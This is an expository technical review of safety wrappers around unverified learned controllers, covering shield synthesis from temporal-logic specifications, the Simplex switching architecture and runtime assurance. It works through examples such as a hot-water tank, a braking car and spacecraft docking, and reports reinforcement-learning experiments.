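# Shields, runtime assurance and assume-guarantee contracts around unverified learned components

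## What is a safety wrapper, and why use one around a learned component?

A safety wrapper is a verified component that limits what an unverified component can cause. The unverified component flies the aircraft, steers the car or picks a robot's next move. The wrapper monitors what that component is about to do and overrules it when safety is at stake. In this field, verifying a system means proving mathematically that it meets a stated requirement, rather than testing it on a sample of cases. Wrappers are particularly well suited to learned components, meaning policies and perception modules produced by training, whose behaviour nobody has verified.

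The unverified part can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes how a student F-16 pilot lost consciousness over Arizona in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic ground-collision system, whose designers did not have to prove anything about the pilot, then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

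### Why not verify the network itself?

A neural network computes its output through layers of simple units, commonly ReLUs, which pass on positive inputs and otherwise output zero. A proof about the network has to cover both cases for every unit, and 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that splits into cases only when necessary, and used it to prove several properties of 45 prototype networks for collision avoidance in unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs. The paper also showed that verifying even simple properties of a network is NP-complete, which roughly means that every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case.

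The tools have improved a good deal since then, and the best now accept Transformers, the architecture behind language models. Even so, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, write that neural network verification "remains an open problem". They give a modest example of a single competition task, which is to prove, before a timeout, that no change below a fixed size to one image of a handwritten digit alters the network's answer.

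*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety requirements concern objects, distances and the passage of time, whereas a perception network works on pixels. A faster solver would not help an engineer who cannot write "the car never hits a pedestrian" as a condition on the network's input. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) also stresses that nobody knows in advance how an agent that is still learning will behave, so there is nothing fixed to verify.

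### Moving the burden of proof

A wrapper shifts the proof from the learned component to a part small enough to verify. Sha illustrates this with list sorting in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose a programmer has verified bubble sort, which is simple but slow, and also has a fast sorting program too complex to verify. The fast program runs first. A small verified layer lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any, then checks in a single pass whether the result is in order. If the fast program misses its deadline or the list is out of order, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The output is therefore correct whatever the fast program does.

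The proof covers only bubble sort, the checking layer and the timer, so nobody has to redo it when the fast program changes. Hobbs and colleagues note the same advantage for controllers, where verifying safety gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex. This is probably the main reason to wrap a network that its developers retrain every few weeks. But Hobbs and colleagues caution that a wrapper should raise confidence in a system whose main controller already deserves some, not substitute for a trustworthy controller.

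A program can check whether a list is sorted, but there is often no way to check whether a steering command is correct. Sha's approach executes the command anyway, provided the simple controller could still recover from the resulting state.

### The basic terms

The standard model of an agent acting under uncertainty is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which each action in a state gives a probability distribution over next states. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an introductory article, uses a delivery drone on a grid as its running example. The states are the grid cells and the actions are the four compass directions. Wind makes the outcome uncertain. From one cell, flying north takes the drone north with probability *p* and diagonally into a building with probability 1 − *p*.

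A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions based on what it has observed, such as "fly north until level with the target, then east". In reinforcement learning, the agent learns its policy by trial and error, aiming to maximize the expected total of numerical rewards. A trace is the sequence of states and actions in one run, such as "cell 2A, north, cell 2B, east, cell 3B".

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) distinguishes two kinds of requirement on traces. A safety property, such as "the drone never hits a building", can only be violated within a finite part of a trace, after which no continuation can repair the damage. A liveness property, such as "the drone eventually reaches its destination", requires that something good eventually happens. No finite trace can violate it, because the good thing may still happen later. Adding a deadline turns this example into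 a safety property, since a drone that must arrive within 30 minutes has failed if it is still flying after that. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "reach the depot and touch nothing on the way" combines the liveness property of reaching the depot with the safety property of touching nothing on the way. Wrappers deal mainly with safety properties.

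To judge an action before it happens, a wrapper needs an environment model, which describes how the world might behave. Designers compute the wrapper from this model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. In the paper's model, water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open and not at all when it is closed, and flows out at 0 to 1 litres per second. The model can omit many other details, including how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, which the agent has to learn. Such a simplified model is called an abstraction. For the proof to apply to the real tank, the abstraction must allow everything the tank can do, and it may allow more.

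### The safe set

Hobbs and colleagues imagine a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, so its state doesn't break a rule against collisions, but it is going to crash.

Let *d* be the distance to the wall, *v* the car's speed towards it and *b* the strongest deceleration the brakes can deliver. The car can stop in time exactly when

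*v*² ≤ 2*bd*.

If *b* is 8 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, the car needs about 125 metres to stop from 100 miles per hour. With two feet left, it can stop only if it is going 7 miles per hour or less.

The safe set consists of the states that satisfy the inequality, plus those in which the car is standing still or moving away from the wall. These are the states from which some strategy avoids every unsafe state forever. Game theorists call this set the winning region, and control theorists call it a control invariant set. In some states outside it, the car has not yet collided but can no longer avoid doing so. A wrapper therefore has to keep the system in the safe set, which means acting at the set's edge, before anything has gone wrong. In much of the older work on runtime enforcement, as Könighofer and colleagues observe, the enforcer steps in only when a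 trace is about to violate its specification, which is too late for a car.

Computing the whole safe set is often infeasible for systems with many variables. Engineers then use a smaller set within which a known manoeuvre, such as full braking, is certain to keep the system safe. This reduces performance because the wrapper intervenes earlier than it has to.

The proof also depends on the braking figure *b* being correct. If ice halves *b*, the stopping distance doubles to 250 metres, and a wrapper that uses the dry-road figure will allow the car into states from which it cannot stop in time. The braking figure is therefore part of the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. The trusted base also includes the speed and distance sensors, the brakes and the wrapper's own code. Sha adds two conditions. Faults in the complex software must not be able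 to corrupt the simple component, and the simple component must always run on time. A network that uses too much processor time could make the wrapper fail even if the wrapper's logic is correct.

The wrapper is designed to keep an unverified driving policy out of the trusted base, but a learned perception module may still be part of that base. If the wrapper takes its distance reading from a neural network, the guarantee depends on the accuracy of that reading.

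### Three families

A shield is a wrapper, computed from a formal specification and a model of the environment, that blocks or replaces unsafe actions. It can be placed before the agent, where it provides a list of safe actions at each step, or after the agent, where it lets safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones. For example, if the wind could carry a northbound drone into a building, a shield placed before the agent removes north from the list, and the agent can choose any of the remaining actions. Designers find the safe actions by solving a game in which the environment is the opponent.

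The Simplex architecture switches between whole controllers. A high-performing but unverified advanced controller normally has command, a simpler baseline controller stands by, and a trusted decision module determines which controller's command the system executes. Sha sees the same principle in the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated normal controller is meant to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that a secondary controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, can stabilise. Safety filters are closely related, but many of them adjust the main controller's command as little as safety requires instead of handing over control entirely.

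Assume-guarantee contracts divide a proof between components. Each contract states what a component guarantees when an assumption about its surroundings holds. For example, a camera module's contract might be that in daylight its distance estimate is within half a metre of the true distance. The braking controller's contract might be that the car stops short of the wall whenever the estimate is that accurate. If both contracts hold, the car stops short of the wall in daylight, and two teams can work on the components separately. Zheng and colleagues recommend contracts for learned components, but they treat a contract as a record of what a component should do and under which conditions. The evidence that the component does it has to come from elsewhere.

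### Where the designs came from

Supervisory control came first. In 1987 Ramadge and Wonham, in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, studied systems that move by discrete events, such as production lines. A supervisor can disable some events, such as a machine starting, but not others, such as the machine breaking down. A set of permitted behaviours is "controllable" if no uncontrollable event can lead out of it, which is much the same idea as the safe set. Their 1989 survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, gives the example of a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms with one-way doors. The supervisor can close all but one of the doors. It must keep the animals apart, and able to return to their starting rooms, while leaving them as much freedom as possible. The solution is to shut either animal in its starting room once the other has left its own. The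 aim of interfering as little as possible carried over to shields.

The Simplex architecture grew out of the difficulty of changing software in a running plant. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a factory that rejected a process improvement already demonstrated on a pilot plant. The change required editing several hundred lines of control code whose author had left, and the last attempt to edit it had stopped production. Running several copies of the software and taking a majority vote does not solve this problem, because upgrading a minority of the copies has no effect and upgrading the majority makes the system fail if the new version has a bug. Simplex instead allowed the versions to differ, so long as each met the same safety requirements. Sha's "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001)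 restated the idea in general form. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation from Sha's group, summarises it as switching between a high-assurance and a high-performance control subsystem.

Shields started in hardware. In *Shield Synthesis* (2015), Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues consider a traffic-light controller too complex to verify, with pedestrian buttons, car sensors and algorithms that adapt to the weather. They attach a small circuit that enforces three rules, including that the highway and the farm road never both have a green light. Only the circuit, or the procedure that generates it, then needs to be certified against those rules. In 2017, Alshiekh and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning and added an abstraction of the environment so that the shield could plan ahead.

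### Why a penalty is not enough

In reinforcement learning, a seemingly easier alternative is to give the agent a negative reward whenever it does something unsafe, but the agent then has to commit violations to learn that they are penalised. Even after training, an agent that maximises expected reward will risk a violation if the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. If a crash loses 100 points, and a shortcut gains 2 points at a 1 per cent risk of crashing, taking the shortcut gains 1 point on average. Larger penalties reduce the risk but do not put a proven bound on it.

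Two small grid-world experiments in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* show both effects. In one, a delivery drone had to evade a second drone, which the shield's model treated as actively trying to collide with it. The unshielded learner, penalised for each violation, eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward, but it committed violations while learning. The shielded learner committed none and converged in a fraction of the time. In the other experiment, the wind had a 5 per cent chance of displacing the drone. The unshielded learner settled on the shortest and narrowest route past the buildings despite the penalty, with a relatively high risk of hitting one. A shield that tolerated no risk sent the drone on a longer route, which lowered its final reward.

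Designers can also combine the two methods by penalising the agent each time the shield overrides it, so that it learns which actions are unsafe without carrying them out. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the final policy may still include unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

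## How is a shield computed, and what does its proof cover?

An engineer writes down what must never happen and how the environment might behave, and an algorithm computes a shield from these. Alshiekh and colleagues work through the algorithm for their hot-water tank, an example small enough to follow from start to finish.

The tank holds 100 litres, gains at most 2 litres per second with the valve open, and loses at most 1. It must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The agent's task is to save heating energy within these rules.

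### Turning the requirements into a game

The specification is written in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step". The tank's specification has four parts:

- G(level > 0)
- G(level < 100)
- G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))
- G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

The third line means that if the valve is open now and closed one second from now, it must still be closed two and three seconds from now. The fourth line is the same rule for opening.

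Standard algorithms translate any safety formula in this logic into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a trace one step at a time and enters an error state as soon as the trace breaks a rule. The states serve as memory, and for the valve rule they must record whether the valve is open or closed and whether it last switched one, two or at least three seconds ago.

The environment model becomes an automaton too. It enters its error state when the tank does something the model rules out, such as gaining 3 litres in a second. The model is a valid abstraction if the real tank can never drive the automaton into that state. The model separates possible behaviour from impossible behaviour without assigning probabilities, so the engineer needn't know how often the inflow reaches 2 litres per second.

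The algorithm then combines the two automata into a game. Each position pairs a state of the specification automaton with a state of the model. In each round, the environment chooses the next observation, the system chooses an action, and both automata move to their next states. The system wins if the specification automaton never enters its error state. The tank's game has 602 positions, about six valve situations times roughly a hundred water levels.

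### Working backwards to the safe set

The safe set consists of the positions from which the system can win. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes the usual way to find it. The algorithm starts with an unsafe set, which contains the positions where a rule is already broken. It then adds every position where, whatever the agent does, the environment's response could lead into the unsafe set. It repeats this step until there is nothing new to add. The remaining positions form the safe set.

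Suppose the tank's level is 98 and its valve has been open for two seconds, so it has to stay open for one more. Closing the valve would break the valve rule, and leaving it open could bring the level to 100, so the first round adds this position to the dangerous set. The second round adds the position with the level at 96 and the valve open for one second, because a second later the level could be 98 and the valve would still have to stay open.

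Suppose the valve has been closed for a while and the level is 94. Opening it could bring the level to 96 after one second, which is the position that the second round added. But the agent can also leave the valve closed, so the current position is safe and only opening the valve is unsafe.

In each safe position, the shield allows exactly those actions that are certain to lead to another safe position. Three seconds with the valve open add at most 3 × 2 = 6 litres, which would raise the level from 93 to 99, so the shield allows opening at level 93 and blocks it at any higher level. After the valve closes, up to 3 litres could drain before it can open again, so the shield keeps an open valve open until the level reaches 4. An enforcer that checked only one second ahead would let the agent open the valve at level 94, and the tank might then overflow unless the enforcer broke the valve rule.

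The search takes time proportional to the size of the game, and computing the tank's shield took less than a second. But each extra variable multiplies the number of positions, and ten variables with ten values each give ten billion combinations. Designers therefore leave out anything that doesn't affect safety, such as a drone's destination. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that the best methods can handle billions of states. For systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, Könighofer and colleagues note that computing the least restrictive enforcer is undecidable in general, meaning no algorithm can do it in every case. Designers of these systems have to simplify the dynamics or accept a more restrictive enforcer.

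### What the proofs establish

Alshiekh and colleagues prove two things about the shield, the first of which is correctness. A run starts in the safe set. From any safe position, whatever the environment does next, at least one action leads to another safe position, and the shield allows only such actions. The run therefore never leaves the safe set, and the agent always has an allowed action. Since each position includes the state of the specification automaton, a run that stays in the safe set has broken no rule. The proof assumes nothing about how the agent chooses among the allowed actions, so it holds for untrained and trained networks alike.

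The second result is minimum interference, which means that the shield blocks an action only if it has to. The shield blocks an action when the environment could force a violation afterwards. Because the specification is a safety property, that violation would come after finitely many steps. The proof constructs an environment that fits the same model and the same history, and in which everything the model allows has a positive probability. In this environment, the blocked action would lead to a violation with positive probability, whatever the agent did later. So a shield that allowed the action could not guarantee safety in every environment that fits the model, even if the action would have been harmless in the actual one.

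This makes the shield the least restrictive one for the model, but it may still be more restrictive than the real tank requires. If the real inflow never exceeds 1.5 litres per second, opening the valve at level 94 is harmless, because three seconds add at most 4.5 litres. The shield blocks it anyway, because the model assumes that inflow can reach 2 litres per second. A more cautious model reduces performance, and the theorem doesn't limit by how much.

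The guarantee also covers only what the specification and model express. A shield can keep a system out of every state labelled "collision", but *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that a shield cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

### The paradise state

When the environment makes a move that the model rules out, such as a burst pipe making the level jump from 50 to 100 in a second, Alshiekh and colleagues send the game to a "paradise state", in which the system has won whatever happens next. If the game allowed such moves and counted the result as a loss for the system, the environment could win from any position and there would be no safe set.

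This is reasonable, since nobody can guarantee the safety of a tank that might do anything. But every action taken in the paradise state leads to a winning position, so a shield built exactly this way allows every action from then on. If the level rises by 3 litres in a second just once, the shield no longer protects the tank, even if the tank then returns to normal. The correctness theorem therefore guarantees that the system meets its specification only as long as the environment has not departed from the model.

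Reaching the paradise state proves that the model is wrong, so an engineer could make it trigger an alarm. For a system that ends up outside the safe set, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests a fallback such as braking or landing. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a software library whose shields allow only the least risky actions in that situation. However, the library calculates those risks from the same model, so they may be wrong if the model is.

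### Before or after the agent

The same game yields a shield that can go either before or after the agent. If the shield comes before the agent, the learning algorithm must accept a list of allowed actions, called a mask. Several popular algorithms, including proximal policy optimisation (PPO), have versions that accept masks.

A shield placed after the agent works with any learning algorithm, and even with a policy that has finished training, because the agent needs no information about the shield. But the designer has to decide what should replace an unsafe action. If opening the tank's valve is unsafe, the only alternative is to keep it closed, but a car with eight possible headings may have several safe ones. Alshiekh and colleagues use a fixed safe action for each situation, or have the agent rank its actions so that the shield can take the highest-ranked safe one.

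The choice affects what the agent gets to try. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare several options for continuous actions such as steering angles:

- Replacing an unsafe action with the closest safe one makes the agent try actions at the edge of the safe range too often.
- Replacing it with a fixed emergency manoeuvre makes the agent try that manoeuvre too often.
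- Replacing it with a random safe action spreads the agent's experience evenly, but makes it harder for the agent to exploit what it has learned.
- A mask leaves the agent's way of exploring unchanged, but it is hard to compute when there are infinitely many actions. The version that Krasowski and colleagues propose requires the allowed actions to form a box centred in the full range, which can exclude many safe actions.

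In tests on balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simulated quadrotor, all the methods kept the system safe, and replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms. Two benchmarks are limited evidence, but they suggest that replacement, the simplest design, is a reasonable choice.

### Does learning still converge?

Many reinforcement learning algorithms come with a proof that, given enough experience, they converge to an optimal policy on any MDP. Alshiekh and colleagues argue that these proofs still apply when a shield is added, because the environment and the shield together form a new MDP. In this MDP, an unsafe action is either unavailable or has the effect of the action that replaces it.

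This argument allows the replacement rule to involve chance, but the rule's probabilities must not change over time. It therefore does not cover training while a shield is being relaxed, which *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests doing as the agent becomes more proficient. The agent must also be able to observe the shield's state, unless the latest observation already determines it. In the tank, whether the agent may close the valve depends on how long the valve has been open, which the agent cannot tell from the water level alone.

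Convergence to the best policy in the shielded environment does not guarantee that this policy is good. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with a perfect filter, the best policy an agent can learn achieves as much reward as the best policy that never violates safety, provided the same filter stays on after training. A perfect filter leaves an action alone if the system could stay safe forever afterwards, and otherwise replaces it with an action that meets this condition.

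A perfect filter never alters a safe policy, so every safe policy is still available and earns the same reward as before. The filter turns any other policy into a safe one, so no filtered policy can do better than the best safe policy.

The theorem assumes that the environment does not change and that training always starts in the safe set. It covers the final result of training but not how long training takes. A shield computed from a cautious model is also not a perfect filter, as the example of the tank at level 94 shows. The agent may then lose some reward because of the model's caution rather than shielding itself.

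### Who gets the credit for a replaced action?

Suppose the tank's agent proposes opening the valve at level 95 and the shield keeps it closed. The environment then returns a reward, and the learning algorithm has to attribute it to an action. Krasowski and colleagues list four options. The algorithm can credit the proposed action, credit the proposed action but subtract a penalty, credit the executed action, or record two experiences, one with the penalised proposal and one with the executed action.

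If the proposed action gets the credit, the agent learns that opening the valve at level 95 works well, which is true only while the shield is there. Crediting the executed action seems more accurate, and *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends it. But this can fail badly with on-policy algorithms such as PPO, which are designed to learn from actions their current policy has chosen.

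Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents with various wrappers and ways of assigning credit. One task was to dock a spacecraft in two dimensions while keeping to a speed limit that falls as the spacecraft nears its target. With PPO and a wrapper that switched to a backup controller, agents credited with the executed action never docked in the final tests. Agents trained with the same wrapper, but given a penalty whenever it intervened, docked 88 per cent of the time. Crediting the executed action did no harm in a pendulum task with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from actions that another policy chose.

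Another difficulty is that when the wrapper substitutes the closest safe action, the agent's reward doesn't reflect how far its proposal was from safe. If the sharpest safe turn is 10 degrees, proposals of 15 and 40 degrees both become turns of 10 degrees and earn the same reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. A common remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. In earlier experiments reviewed in the paper, agents trained with this penalty often did better than agents with a constant penalty or none.

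Markgraf and colleagues also compare treating the filter as part of the environment with building it into the policy network. Aliasing did more damage when the filter was inside the network, because the learning signal passes back through the filter and partly vanishes there. But with a suitable extra penalty, the built-in filter could match or outperform the other design.

Penalising interventions also improved performance in the experiments of Krasowski and colleagues, but a penalty changes what the agent is optimising. In one of the grid worlds that Alshiekh and colleagues tested, the only agent that found the best route had no penalty and ranked three actions at a time. Unpenalised agents that proposed a single action learned a worse route, so removing the penalty was not enough on its own.

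### When shields speed up learning

Alshiekh and colleagues ran their 2017 experiments in four settings:

- In two grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls. One world also had bombs and the other a moving opponent.
- A simulated car had to drive around a block.
- In the Atari game *Seaquest*, a submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out.
- The agent controlling the water tank had to save energy.

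The shielded agents broke none of the rules. They tended to learn faster than unshielded agents in the grid worlds, the car simulation and the tank, and performed about the same in *Seaquest*. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of its training. Part of the advantage in the grid worlds arose because an agent could update its estimates for up to four actions at once when the shield rejected its ranked proposals.

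In the drone demonstrations of November 2025 in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the shield's strictness strongly affected how well agents learned. When the hard part of the task was evading a hostile drone, the shield handled the evasion and the agent only had to learn the delivery route. In the windy grid, the paper also tested shields that accept some risk. These blocked an action only if the chance of a crash in the next 20 steps would exceed 3 or 5 per cent even if the drone flew as safely as possible afterwards. Agents with these shields learned faster and collected more reward than both unshielded agents and agents whose shield accepted no risk. The agents with risk-accepting shields could still fly between the buildings, only slightly further from the walls.

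In 2026, Pranger and Könighofer reported similar results on MiniGridSafe, a set of small grid worlds they designed to test shields. In one, the agent has to cross slippery tiles near lava, with a 10 per cent chance of slipping. With shields whose risk thresholds were 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent, the agent earned high rewards early in training and fell into the lava only a few times. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. In another world, the agent has to avoid a patrolling adversary. With a shield that accepted no risk, it quickly learned to reach the goal. Without a shield, it never learned to evade the adversary, and the number of times it was caught rose steadily. Each result is an average over five runs.

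These comparisons give the shield accurate knowledge of the environment, which the unshielded agent has to acquire by trial and error. The grid-world shields of 2017 used exact models, and MiniGridSafe generates the shield's model automatically from the environment. An engineer with only a rough model should expect a smaller benefit from shielding. The environments are also small, because TempestPy has to list every state of the model explicitly.

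Hamilton and colleagues raise a more serious objection to the wider literature on safe reinforcement learning. When they tried to replicate published comparisons, they found that in some, only the safe agents had easier starting positions or tuned settings. In others, only the ordinary agents had to learn how to carry on after a crash. Once they corrected for such differences, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

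Oh and colleagues' experiments help explain when a filter actually speeds up learning. They trained a simulated robot car on two tasks, with and without a filter, using the same learning algorithm and training budget. In one, the car received more reward for circling quickly inside a walled square. The filtered car learned much faster and ended with a higher reward. In the other, the car had to reach a goal among pillars, and the filter made little difference to learning. The version of the filter with a valid guarantee allowed no violations in either task.

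They explain that circling at speed tends to take the car towards the walls, so an unfiltered agent wastes much of its training on crashes. By contrast, the route to the goal is often clear anyway, so the filter has little to prevent. The drone results also fit this explanation. Shields seem to help most when pursuing reward leads the agent into danger that is hard to learn to avoid.

Wrappers can also help agents act less often. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trains agents to control a system with as few updates as possible. Training without the wrapper and its penalty shortened the average interval between updates from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum, and from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds on a cart balancing a pole. The experiment removed both together, so it cannot show which mattered more.

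### When they get in the way

A shield can also slow learning. Visiting unsafe states may help an agent generalise, and a strict shield may keep it from finding the best policy. In an extreme case from three-dimensional docking, one of the wrappers that Hamilton and colleagues tested was meant to make the smallest safe correction but intervened at every step. Agents trained without a wrapper docked in 80 per cent of tests when left alone, and in 3 per cent when this wrapper was switched on.

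Wrappers that intervene late leave the agent more room to explore. In the docking experiments, wrappers that switched to a backup controller at the last moment eventually led to better agents than those that made frequent small corrections, although the small corrections brought success earlier in training. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that constant correction gives the agent less varied experience to learn from.

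They also conclude that on-policy algorithms benefit more from a wrapper than off-policy ones. This conclusion is less certain, because the designers of the docking tasks chose the rewards with PPO in mind, and SAC hardly ever docked under any conditions.

### When agents come to depend on the wrapper

An agent that trains behind a wrapper may never learn to manage without it. To check for this, Hamilton and colleagues tested each trained agent 100 times with the wrapper on and 100 times with it off. The table gives results for PPO on two-dimensional docking, averaged over ten agents per row. The last column gives the number of speed-limit violations in each test.

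| Wrapper used in training | Penalty for interventions | Docked, wrapper on | Docked, wrapper off | Violations per test, wrapper off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches to a backup controller, judging safety by simulation | No | 92% | 34% | 148 |
| Switches to a backup controller, judging safety by simulation | Yes | 73% | 46% | 148 |
| Switches to a backup controller, using a predefined safe set | No | 85% | 83% | 155 |
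| Switches to a backup controller, using a predefined safe set | Yes | 88% | 89% | 1.2 |
| Makes the smallest correction, using a predefined safe set | No | 96% | 23% | 127 |
| Makes the smallest correction, using a predefined safe set | Yes | 93% | 80% | 153 |

The docking rate alone can be misleading. Agents in the third row docked almost as often without the wrapper, but they broke the speed limits about 155 times per test. Only the agents in the fourth row had learned to do the task and mostly respect the limits on their own. They still broke a limit about once per test, which supports Alshiekh and colleagues' warning that a shield has to stay in place after training.

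Agents do not always come to depend on the wrapper. In the pendulum task, PPO agents did equally well with and without it, except when they received credit for the executed action. By the end of training, the wrapper had nothing left to correct. In the docking tasks, dependence varied from one agent to the next, even when only the random seed differed. Penalizing interventions made dependence less likely, but the docking penalty was only 0.001 points per step of intervention, compared with a reward of 1 point for docking. Hamilton and colleagues did not test larger penalties.

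Whether an agent's reliance on the filter matters depends partly on what happens after training. The theorem of Oh and colleagues assumes that the filter stays on, in which case an agent loses nothing by relying on it. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) takes advantage of this by training and operating robots with the same filter, and the robots learn tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides. The drawback is that a filter failure then does more damage, because the agent may not have learned to act safely without it.

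Adding a wrapper only after training keeps the policy from depending on it, but a policy trained without the wrapper may keep proposing the same unsafe action and being overruled, so that the system swings back and forth. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a shield which waits until the last moment can also force the agent into safe but inefficient behaviour. Adding a wrapper late can still help. In two-dimensional docking, PPO agents trained with neither a wrapper nor a safety penalty docked in 27 per cent of tests on their own, and in 73 per cent when Hamilton and colleagues switched on the wrapper from the first row of the table.

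## How does the Simplex architecture keep a system safe when its main controller is untrusted?

Several of the spacecraft-docking wrappers that Hamilton and colleagues tested used the Simplex architecture, which switches to a backup controller when danger approaches. At every control step, a decision module checks the command from the unverified advanced controller, which may be a trained network, a human pilot or a complex control program. The module then executes either that command or one from the backup, a simpler baseline controller.

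### The case for a simple core

Sha starts from systems that must rely on a component nobody can verify. After major surgery, a patient may operate a pump that delivers morphine, which is lethal in large doses. Nobody can verify what the patient will do, but the pump must be certifiably safe regardless. In flight control, the autopilot meets Level A, the strictest level of the aviation software standard DO-178B, but it takes steering commands from a guidance system too complex to certify above Level C. The flight controls as a whole must still meet Level A.

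As with list sorting, Sha's answer is to verify only a simple part of the system. The decision module checks whether the baseline controller could recover after a command, not whether the command is a good one. An advanced controller that flies in circles without purpose would pass every check, because the checks cover only safety.

The safety proof is by induction. Let S be a set of acceptable states such that the baseline controller, starting anywhere in S, always keeps the system in S. Suppose the system starts in S. At each step, the decision module predicts the state that the advanced controller's command would produce. If that state is in S, the module executes the command. Otherwise, it executes the baseline controller's command. Both cases keep the system in S, so it never leaves S. The proof holds for any advanced controller, provided that the prediction is accurate and the baseline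 controller works throughout S.

The set S is often smaller than the full safe set because it contains only the states from which one baseline controller succeeds. For example, an aircraft whose baseline manoeuvre is a straight pull-up must start climbing early when it approaches a cliff, even if a sharp turn would still work several seconds later.

### Deriving the switching rule for a braking car

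Hobbs and colleagues use position *x*₁ and speed *x*₂ to describe a car approaching a wall. The position is zero at the wall and negative in front of it, so the car is −*x*₁ metres away. The speed is positive when the car moves towards the wall. The controller chooses an acceleration *u* between −1 (full braking) and 1 (full acceleration), here in metres per second squared.

From speed *x*₂, full braking stops the car after *x*₂ seconds and *x*₂²/2 metres. The car can therefore avoid the wall exactly when *x*₂²/2 is at most −*x*₁, which is the same as

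*x*₂² ≤ −2*x*₁.

This is the stopping rule from the first section with *b* = 1. The difference between the two sides gives a safety margin:

*h* = −2*x*₁ − *x*₂².

Since *x*₁ changes at the rate *x*₂, and *x*₂ changes at the rate *u*, the margin changes at the rate −2*x*₂(1 + *u*). Full braking keeps the margin constant, and the car stops *h*/2 metres short of the wall. Any gentler command reduces the margin while the car moves forward. Once *h* reaches zero, full braking is the only safe command.

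The switching rule follows from this. The decision module predicts the state one control step ahead and calculates *h* for that state. If *h* is zero or more, the module executes the advanced controller's command; otherwise it brakes.

Hobbs and colleagues simulate a car that starts at rest 1.75 metres from the wall. The advanced controller always commands full acceleration, and a decision is made every tenth of a second. The rule lets the car accelerate for 1.3 seconds. By then it is 0.905 metres from the wall and travelling at 1.3 metres per second, with a margin of 0.12. Another tenth of a second of acceleration would reduce the margin to −0.42, so the module brakes. If the baseline controller keeps control, the car stops 6 centimetres from the wall.

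Monitors that check only the current state, without predicting the next one, need a buffer ε and should brake when *h* ≤ ε. The buffer must cover the most that *h* can fall between two checks, which is 0.54 for a car moving at 1.3 metres per second and checked every tenth of a second. In one example, Hobbs and colleagues print this kind of condition with the inequality reversed. Taken literally, it would engage the baseline controller deep inside the safe set and return control to the advanced controller near the boundary. Their explanation has the baseline controller take over near the boundary, which agrees with *h* ≤ ε.

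The designer also has to decide when the advanced controller gets control back. If the module returns control as soon as the next command is safe, the car brakes until it slows to 0.2 metres per second, accelerates for a single step, then has to brake again. Engineers call this rapid switching chattering, and it can wear out actuators and make the ride unpleasant. A latched design avoids it by keeping the baseline controller in charge until a separate condition is met, such as the car has stopped or a human has looked at the problem.

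### Precomputed sets and simulated recoveries

A single inequality describes the car's safe set, but for most vehicles nobody can write down the full set. Engineers can instead find a smaller set in advance by looking for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that never increases under the baseline controller. If the system starts in a state where this quantity is below a fixed value, the baseline controller keeps it below that value. For systems with many variables, such functions are hard to find, and the regions they give may be much smaller than the true safe set.

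The other option is to simulate the recovery while the system is running. For each proposed command, the decision module predicts the next state and then simulates the baseline controller from there for a fixed time. It accepts the command if the simulated run breaks no rule and ends in a backup set, a small set of states in which the system can stay safe indefinitely. The backup set can be standing still in a safe place for a car, circling for an aeroplane, or following an orbit around its target that requires no fuel for a spacecraft.

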